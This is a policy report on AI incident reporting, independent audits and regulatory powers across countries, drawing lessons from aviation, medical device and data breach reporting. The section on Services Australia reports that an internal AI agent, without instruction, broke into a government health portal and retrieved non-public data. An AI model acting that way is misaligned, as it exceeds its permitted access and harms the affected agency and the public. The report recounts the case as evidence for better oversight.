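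The other Indian proposals deliberately avoid penalties, which no other jurisdiction in the mapping does. The government's AI guidelines propose a national incident database to which companies could report without fear of punishment, and a committee advising on AI in finance recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. This may produce franker reports than a fine would, but it gives companies that prefer not to report no reason to do so.

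Israel has adapted its existing system for reporting financial crime to cover some misuse of AI. Banks and other financial bodies already report suspected money laundering and terrorist financing to a dedicated authority. In a published list of warning signs, that authority tells them to file a report when the suspicion arises from generative AI or deepfakes, such as when a customer uses a synthetic face to pass an identity check. Officials can then pick out the reports involving AI and look for a pattern. The system does not cover AI failures unrelated to these crimes, such as a bank's chatbot giving ruinous investment advice.

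South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the mapping besides the EU to have legislated binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI, yet its AI statute created no channel for reporting serious incidents. Under Article 32, companies with the largest systems submit the results of their safety work to the science minister, as the journalist 김 (2026) explains in the ZDNet Korea article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*. In the ministry's drafts, these submissions are yearly after the first, so a company might not report a February accident to the minister until the following winter.

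Korea's reporting provision is in guidelines for the financial sector, which ask companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. The words "may occur" make this broader than most binding laws, since a bank would report a dangerous fault in its trading software before it cost anyone money. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a provider generally updates its safety documents after a near miss only if it judges that the near miss materially undermines the case for the model's safety. But the Korean guidelines, which the supervisor wrote only for the companies it supervises, are voluntary and carry no penalty.

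The science ministry may fill part of the gap. During the mapping, it was consulting on a draft notification, a form of implementing rule, for operators of systems above the computing threshold. If the final version includes incident reporting, it will cover the few frontier models that exceed 10^26 operations and leave out almost every chatbot built by a Korean start-up. 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*, reports that a working group began drafting amendments to the statute in September and is also considering AI agents and AI in physical machines. Those amendments would be the better opportunity to create a reporting duty that doesn't depend on a model's size.

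### Dangerous advice that nobody has to report

Suppose a man in Mumbai asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he can stop taking his epilepsy tablets, and it tells him he can. Three days later he has a seizure on a staircase and fractures his skull.

None of the existing reporting channels is meant for a chatbot that gives bad advice about tablets. CERT-In would not receive a report, because nobody attacked the chatbot and it never went offline. A data protection authority wouldn't receive one either, since the conversation stayed private. The rules for intermediaries require a report only for certain offences, and bad advice is unlikely to be one. The company sells a general assistant, so it probably has no duties under medical device law.

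The result would be much the same if he lived in Seoul or Tel Aviv, because the Korean guidelines apply to financial companies and the Israeli warning signs concern financial crime. In Vietnam, by contrast, the provider would probably have to report the injury if it learned of it. In the EU, Article 55 could require the provider to report serious harm to the man's health if the model was one with systemic risk.

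If a hacker had altered the chatbot's answers, the company would have six hours to tell CERT-In. If the chatbot had also shown the man's medical history to another user, many countries' data protection laws would require a report. His skull fracture would be the same in each case, but the duty to report would depend on a detail that may have nothing to do with why he was hurt. A report about the leak could leave out the seizure.

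The main weakness of using existing reporting systems for AI is that their triggers were written for other problems, so an AI failure gets reported only when it happens to resemble one of those problems. A country can therefore have several fast, well-run reporting systems and still learn about the epilepsy case from a newspaper.

### Why a country might still borrow

An existing regulator can start asking for reports next month, while a new reporting channel takes years to build. The regulator already knows the companies it supervises, and they know whom to call. It also has staff who can read a technical report, and often has the power to inspect or fine. In a country with no general AI law, an existing regulator may be the only route for reports.

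A bank's relationship with its supervisor also gives some force to rules that create no legal duty. A bank that ignores a letter from its supervisor can expect a question about it at the next inspection. Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of the 21 financial provisions in their sample as enforceable for this reason, although all 21 came from guidance. A new AI agency would have no such relationship with a foreign developer, which might take a long time to answer the same letter.

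Older reporting systems can also be more thorough. Some financial regulators require firms to review their incidents together to find a common cause, and to set limits in advance on how much disruption they can tolerate. If a bank's chatbot misquoted interest rates to three customers in different branches, the review requirement would push the bank to check whether one fault explained all three errors. The mapping found no equivalent requirements in any AI-specific rule.

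Reporting to separate regulators can miss a fault in a model that many companies share. The same model might give wrong answers about interest rates at a bank, drug doses at a hospital and exam rules at a school. Even if all three organisations reported the errors, the reports would go to three regulators, and each would see one isolated mistake. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a body responsible for comparing failures across providers and models. The EU comes closest, but under its rules each provider reports on its own products.

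A country that borrows existing reporting channels could avoid much of this by making two changes. It could change what must be reported, as Israel did, so that a regulator's channel also covers serious harm from AI when no data has leaked and no service has failed. It could then require every regulator to copy its AI reports to one office. Neither change would by itself help the man in Mumbai, because no sector regulator supervises general-purpose chatbots. A country needs a separate reporting duty for such products.

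### The email to Services Australia

Australia learned in September 2026 what happens when an AI incident goes through a reporting channel designed for something else. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, which the agency Services Australia runs. The agent hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of past runs.

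On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The email arrived at 2.42 am and sat unread until a routine check about 35 hours later. Staff began validating the claim on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not find out until nine days after the email.

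OpenAI caused most of the delay. Services Australia's staff read a message about a "security vulnerability", checked it and worked on a repair, which is roughly what the inbox was for. Nothing in that process prompted anyone to ask why an AI system had broken into a government website without being told to, or whether it might do so again elsewhere.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reached a similar conclusion in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review finds that the government's procedures are well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for novel incidents of this kind. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early. The review calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommends that the government consider mandatory AI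 safety reporting with deadlines.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would have a new AI safety regulator, independent evaluation of frontier models and compulsory reporting of AI security breaches (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). Developers would also have to assess risks and keep publishing information about their safety frameworks (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government plans to legislate in 2027 and has not yet decided exactly which companies the rules will cover.

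How the law defines a reportable incident will matter more than the new regulator's name. PM&C recommended a duty that covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, while Albanese spoke of "security breaches". A law limited to security breaches would have covered the Medicare portal incident, but it would not cover a chatbot that persuades a patient to stop taking his tablets.

A domestic law is also limited when the developer, the victim and the next likely target are in different countries. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that sharing risk information across borders was one of the clearest weaknesses. Australia's regulator, for example, could learn of a break-in within days but have no established way to warn its counterpart in Brazil.

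### Britain's gap, two years on

Shaffer Shane's 2024 paper *AI incident reporting*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gave an early warning that the United Kingdom lacked such a system and that its government had no central, up-to-date picture of how AI was failing. Individual regulators would collect some reports, but probably not those on the new kinds of harm that frontier AI can cause.

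The paper named four kinds of incident that the government might miss: failures in highly capable models, such as misaligned agents; mistakes in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits; deliberate misuse, such as using AI to develop biological weapons; and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. As an example of the last kind, it cited the case of a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after an AI system encouraged him to.

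By the end of July 2026, the mapping had found 44 British provisions on general-purpose AI, only two of which dealt with reporting serious incidents. One, a non-binding evaluation template, calls for developers to have a reporting procedure but doesn't specify what should trigger it. The UK government tests frontier models more thoroughly than almost any other, but no AI-specific law requires developers to tell it when one of those models goes wrong in use.

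Shaffer Shane recommended that the government start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, then ask regulators where the worst gaps are, and build a small team that could run a trial database. The first step needs no new powers over private companies, and Brazil's courts and Japan's ministries already have similar rules. Shaffer Shane also suggested that the government might share these reports with the public. It should publish them, because a person whose benefits stop after a software error has more use for the report than the department responsible.

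## Independent audits and regulators with powers

A government that relies on incident reports and published safety frameworks learns only what developers choose to disclose. The usual remedy is independent oversight, which can mean three things: an auditor checks whether a developer follows stated rules, an outside evaluator tests the model, and a regulator can order the developer to make changes.

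Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. An auditor would ask for the test records, but a developer that ran a weak test exactly as promised could pass the audit even if the model were dangerous. An outside evaluator would run its own test and might find that the model gives more help than the developer had noticed. Neither the auditor nor the evaluator could delay the release. A regulator could, but without findings from one of them it might never learn that a delay was needed.

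### What independence requires

An auditing firm that owns no shares in a developer can still depend on it for income. If the developer chooses its auditor each year, a strict firm can expect to lose the contract. This pressure to be lenient is worse in a small market, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only about five frontier labs. A firm that audited all five for equal fees would lose a fifth of that income if one client left. A regulator could weaken the pressure by accrediting auditors, and remove most of it by assigning them to developers.

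Developers normally pay for their own audits, since otherwise taxpayers would. A ban on fees that depend on the result prevents developers from paying auditors more for a favorable finding, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of selling the client consulting work. Some laws therefore also forbid auditors from doing other business with the client for a time before and after the audit.

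An auditor also needs to decide what to examine, because otherwise it sees only what the developer selects. Finally, it needs control over what is published, because a developer that edits the report can remove the most important finding. Some details have to stay secret, but the developer has an interest in withholding more than necessary.

### The Illinois audit step by step

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, sets out the audit in Section 10(d). It works like this:

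1. The developer hires an auditor. The duty binds only large frontier developers. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later, and it recurs every year.
2. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
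3. The developer gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and it may restrict copying and note-taking.
4. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest.
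5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which covers the developer's safety framework, the reports it publishes with new models, its summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore report that a developer had misled the public. Two summaries of the law describe the audit differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes a broader audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a narrower check on whether the developer follows its own safety framework.

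The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, which the audit does not cover. Section 10 does not require auditors to look for unreported incidents, though they might come across one because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents.

The most important limit is that the developer sets the standard it is audited against. Its framework must describe the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, but the Act does not say where those thresholds should be. Suppose one developer sets its threshold at a model that speeds up a trained biologist's work on a pathogen, and another sets it at a model that can guide a beginner through the whole process. The same model might cross the first threshold but fall far short of the second. Both developers could release it with a clean audit, even though only the first had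 added safeguards.

State officials may not see the full report either. The Act gives the agency and the attorney general access on request, but "with redactions". Another provision exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but this helps only if someone can check the justification. Section 10 also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first published report could come well after January 2028.

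A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that fails to report an incident, according to Levi and colleagues. An unfavourable audit brings no automatic penalty, but it may give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its own framework, which is a violation.

### New York dropped its audit before the vote

New York was nearly the first to require independent audits. As introduced, the RAISE Act would have required frontier developers to hire auditors to verify their compliance and to submit annual reports to the attorney general. The legislature never passed the audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), written within days of the June 2025 vote, reports that amendments had already removed it after it raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights is therefore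 mistaken in writing that the state "initially passed" the requirement and stripped it after months of negotiations.

The changes Governor Hochul later negotiated also deleted a ban on releasing models that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill from May 2026, would bring back the audit in a stronger form than Illinois's. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could revoke accreditation. Regulators could bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at a frontier developer for a period afterwards. The verifier would publish the summary, and the attorney general could inspect an unredacted report. The verifier would also have to state whether the developer's redactions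 were justified and where the framework was too unclear to assess properly. The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no action since.

### What New York City's bias audits achieved

Older audit laws give some idea of what to expect. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers may use a covered automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

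The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 75 of 250 men and 40 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the women's ratio is

0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67.

American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination claim.

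Few employers published audit reports or candidate notices under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and lets each employer decide whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

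In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools. The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in about two years, probably because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them.

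Illinois should avoid the worst of this because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Morrison Foerster notes that the state will also publish a list of the large developers that register, so anyone will be able to compare that list with the audits on the companies' websites.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services, so a platform can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply. The Commission named the first 19 in April 2023, and their first audit reports appeared in late 2024.

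The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and must promise not to in the following year. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If its opinion is less than positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The maximum fine for breaching the law is 6% of worldwide turnover.

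| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Limits on payment and other business | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, frontier models, from 2028 | Developer | No fee that depends on the result; no financial interest | Developer, with redactions |
| New York S. 10373, proposed | Developer, from accredited firms after 2028 | No fee that depends on the result; possible limits on later jobs | Verifier, in summary |
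| New York City, hiring tools | Employer or the tool's vendor | No financial interest | Employer, in summary |
| EU, large platforms | Platform | No fee that depends on the result; limits on other services and on years of service | Platform, with redactions |

The European audits have taken place, whereas most New York employers cannot show that theirs have. The effect of the European audits is harder to determine. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from its own investigation, opened in December 2023, almost a year before any audit report was public. A platform may well fix faults before the auditor arrives, and fines would not reflect that.

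The audits also have a milder version of the Illinois problem. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and an auditor has to turn those words into criteria it can check. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform gives its auditor the benchmarks that the platform uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject them, but it would then have to develop its own and defend them to the platform, which is its client.

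### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can examine a general-purpose model without an invitation from its developer. It can start with an information request, like those it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's break-ins. If the answers leave it unclear whether a provider is complying, or if the Office's scientific panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. For the evaluation, it can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

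Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing access to the model.

Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that eleven have a body that evaluates AI. Of these, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland have no enforcement powers. If the British institute found that a model gave real help with making a nerve agent, it could tell the developer, the government and perhaps the public, but it could not make the developer change the model.

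The finding covers only the institutes, not the rest of government. A ministry may be able to act on its institute's results under another law, and the mapping left out China, where the regulator can block a chatbot's launch. A lack of enforcement powers can also help an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation. Developers give the British institute their unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds, and they might share fewer if it could. The EU avoids this problem by making access compulsory, which seems better as long as the Office has staff able to use that access.

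It is doubtful that the Office has enough of them. In November, The Future Society and two other groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as how much computing they used and their test results. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The Office is buying some of that capacity. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has a contract to support the Office's methods for assessing the risk of losing control of a model, one of five areas of systemic risk in which the Office has sought outside help.

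### Outside evaluators work by permission

METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, test frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with the developers. According to research that Schwab and colleagues cite, evaluators find this access inconsistent and get days rather than weeks for testing. If a difficult task takes an AI agent a full day, an evaluator with five days can run many copies at once but can use the results to redesign the test only about four times. No law in the twenty jurisdictions requires developers to give such groups access.

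This dependence matters even if the developer never threatens the evaluator. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result knows that it will be asking the same company for access to the next model. It also relies on the company's employees being willing to explain what the company's documents leave out.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and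 he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company that shows an evaluator its most sensitive systems needs rules about who may share what, and three careless employees could do real damage. The researchers' account is also plausible, and both could be partly true, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more readily against people whose disclosures it dislikes. Either way, employees at every developer now have a reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's question.

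Whistleblower law offers little protection to employees who raise concerns with outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who take concerns about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address them, but it does not list outside evaluators. A legislature could add evaluators engaged by the developer, which would protect employees who speak frankly with METR without protecting leaks to the press.

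### Three proposals before Congress

The White House has secured voluntary commitments to audits from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX), which signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September and agreed on dates on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). If the companies keep to this, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports objected that such commitments cover only what the companies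 allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Approval before release | Who evaluates | Stronger state laws |
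|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not required; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Remain in force |
| MONITOR Act | Required for advanced models | Independent verification organisations | Remain in force |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Remain in force |

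The proposals differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. An overworked agency would delay releases under MONITOR, which requires approval first, but would let models through under FRONTIER, which allows release unless the government steps in. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly notes that the pre-release check in another federal framework would constrain developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity. A licence is the safer default for a model that could do irreversible harm, but it makes staffing urgent, since companies waiting for approval will press the agency to grant it without proper review.

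SAFE AI would put government testers inside the companies to examine models before both internal use and public release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Its weakness is that most measures would start 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the delayed measures would begin around September 2028, after the Illinois audit.

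Congress has been divided all year over whether federal law should override state law. A bipartisan draft in June, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because of that clause. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft in July, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws.

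The change has political drawbacks. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill, is not formally a sponsor of the revised one, and SAFE AI has only one Republican backer. Developers have more reason to accept federal rules that replace fifty sets of state rules than federal rules added to them. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

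Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent. Wilson Sonsini notes that the regime must include independent audits, a condition that California and New York do not impose. A federal audit could replace the Illinois one only if it covered incident reporting as well as risk assessment, although the Illinois audit does not directly cover incident reporting.

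### Objections to mandatory audits

NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and other technology trade groups opposed the Illinois audit as premature, because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop them, and that the audit is modest because it checks whether a developer keeps to its framework, not whether the model is safe. The second reply is a good answer to the complaint about standards, since an auditor can find out whether a promised test took place without a mature science of AI safety.

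However, these audits could give false assurance. A headline announcing that a developer had passed an independent safety audit would wrongly suggest that the auditor had judged the developer to be safe. The risk is greatest when the developer's framework is vague. NYU Stern quotes one commitment that begins "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor could never find a company to have breached, because "may" doesn't require anything. The pending New York bill has the best remedy. It would require verifiers to list unclear passages, so a vague developer would get a worse report than a precise one. Illinois could partly achieve this by issuing guidance that tells auditors to do the same.

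The objection that audits favour large firms is weak against SB 315, which exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less. It has some merit for developers just above that threshold. A $3 million audit would take 0.5% of revenue from a developer that earned $600 million, but 0.015% from one that earned $20 billion. Neither share would be large enough to determine whether a company could afford to train frontier models. The objection is much stronger against rules like New York City's, which can require an audit from a small employer with one hiring tool.

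It is harder to settle who should do the checking. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could bring in expertise that governments struggle to hire. But because developers would be the verifiers' customers, it could also reward leniency, as it did among the agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are so few frontier labs.

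A state that prefers private auditors could still choose them itself instead of leaving the choice to the developer. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors, so that an audit firm's next contract would depend on the state's judgment of its last report.

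## What reporting systems in other industries have achieved

The laws that require AI incident reporting are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. The best available evidence comes from older reporting systems for aircraft, medical devices and data breaches. Legal requirements have produced many reports in those industries, but it is harder to show that the reports reduced harm. Whether they do seems to depend on who receives them and what the recipient can do.

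### How a report can prevent the next accident

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. In 1975, the US government created one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

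An incident reporting system pools reports of events that look isolated to the people involved. An analyst compares the reports and finds a common cause, and someone then changes a procedure or a design.

Incident reporting can fail before anyone files a report. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine safety-critical American industries, describes a loophole in some state data breach laws. The laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

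Reports that do arrive may be impossible to combine. American states adopted different versions of a national list of serious medical errors, which made national trends hard to find, according to the CSET paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). Sidhu and colleagues point out that even complete and consistent reports prevent nothing until someone analyses them. The analyst may also lack the power to act. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, can only recommend changes, so it has to persuade a regulator or the industry to make them.

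A reporting duty can also reduce harm even if nobody analyses the reports. A company that must admit its failures has a reason to prevent them, and people who learn of a danger can protect themselves. Data breach laws rely mainly on these two effects.

### Aviation's two channels

American aviation handles accidents and near misses separately. After an accident, the aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the board reconstructs what happened with the help of flight recorders. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports of unsafe situations from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

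The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, gave the job of running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. A pilot who misread an instruction therefore has something to gain by admitting it. Wei and Heim report that ASRS has received more than two million reports and provided information not available from other sources.

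A system limited to accidents would miss most of this information. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, a duty to report only major harm would cover fewer than 1% of the incidents developers could learn from.

Flying has become much safer since 1975, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Over the same period, airlines adopted better navigation, collision warnings and crew training. ASRS also covered the whole country from the start, so there was no group of American airlines without it to use as a comparison. The evidence that it saved lives is therefore correlational, although the explanation of how it would do so is convincing.

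There are better figures on how many events aviation reporting captures. One study estimated that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Such high coverage helps airports see where the danger is, but it doesn't show that collisions have become less common.

The railways tried to copy ASRS and largely failed. NASA runs their confidential reporting system, as it does ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Those 23 may employ a large share of railway workers, in which case the failure was smaller than the count suggests. Still, a trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to attract most companies. The FAA involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, which probably helped.

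### Medical devices, including those that use AI

The FDA collects mandatory reports from manufacturers and hospitals, and voluntary ones from doctors and patients. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that mandatory reports from manufacturers make up 90% of those in the FDA's central database. A purely voluntary system would probably receive far fewer reports.

The system's effect on patients is less certain. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) credits the FDA's reporting schemes with helping to identify unsafe products and prompt recalls, but does not estimate how many injuries this prevented. A recall that follows a cluster of reports is good evidence that reporting led to action in that case, but it doesn't establish the effect of the whole system, because the manufacturer or a hospital might have found the fault anyway.

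Raw counts can also mislead, because they do not show how often people use a device. Suppose one program for reading brain scans has drawn 40 reports and a competitor only 10. If the first has read 4 million scans and the second 200,000, their rates are

40 / 4 = 10 reports per million scans, and 10 / 0.2 = 50 reports per million scans.

The program with fewer reports is five times as likely to generate a report. Gailmard and colleagues list missing usage figures among the unsolved problems for AI reporting, and a regulator could largely solve this problem by requiring developers to submit those figures.

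A fault in an AI device can be harder to notice than a broken pump. Suppose the scan software misses 6% of strokes in most patients but 12% in one ethnic group. A hospital that treats 25 stroke patients from that group in a year would expect three misses instead of one or two. It could easily attribute the difference to chance or difficult scans, and so would have no malfunction to report. Across forty such hospitals, the software would miss about 120 strokes instead of 60, which would be hard to overlook. Incident reports alone will often miss this kind of fault. To find it, someone has to pool results from ordinary use, including the cases the software got right.

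### More reports or less harm?

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Dixon and Frase point out that between 2016 and 2021, the US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems. After it ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes, it recorded 522 in less than two years.

The order almost certainly revealed crashes that the regulator would otherwise have missed, though neither figure shows whether the cars became safer. The comparison exaggerates the order's effect because one figure counts investigations and the other counts reports, and because the number of cars with these systems was also growing.

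The same problem affects research on data breaches. When a state starts requiring companies to disclose breaches, the statistics begin to include incidents that companies would previously have kept quiet. A law that prevented some breaches could therefore appear to have increased them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) avoided this problem in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by measuring identity theft, which victims report to the federal government whether or not a company has disclosed a breach.

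### What data breach laws achieved

Every US state adopted a breach notification law between 2003 and 2018. Because the states did so in different years, researchers can compare those that had a law with those that did not yet have one. This comparison comes closer to showing cause than anything available for aviation or medical devices, but it assumes that identity theft would have followed similar trends in both groups without the laws.

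Using data from 2002 to 2009, Romanosky and colleagues estimated that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by about 6.1% on average. A 2008 draft of the study, which had data only up to 2006, found no significant effect.

A small overall reduction is what one would expect even from a fairly effective law, because much identity theft has nothing to do with companies' databases. Thieves also steal post and search rubbish. If corporate breaches cause 30% of identity theft and a law prevents a fifth of that, the total falls by

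0.30 × 0.20 = 6%.

A longer study, Vaaler and Greenwood's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), found no reduction in the number or size of breaches between 2005 and 2019. Identity theft fell in the early years, but the study found no significant effect over the whole period. More disclosure could have hidden a real decline in the number of breaches, but the identity theft result is harder to dismiss.

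In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) argues that the laws' average effect hides differences between them. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states. Basic requirements to notify consumers reduced identity theft reports by about 3 to 5%. Requirements to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%, as did rules that covered encrypted data. Identity theft reports rose by about 5% when states required companies to disclose even breaches the companies had judged low-risk.

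That last result has at least two possible explanations. The rule may have done harm by sending people so many warnings that they ignored the important ones. Or the warnings may have prompted people to report thefts they would otherwise have kept to themselves, which would not mean that the rule did harm.

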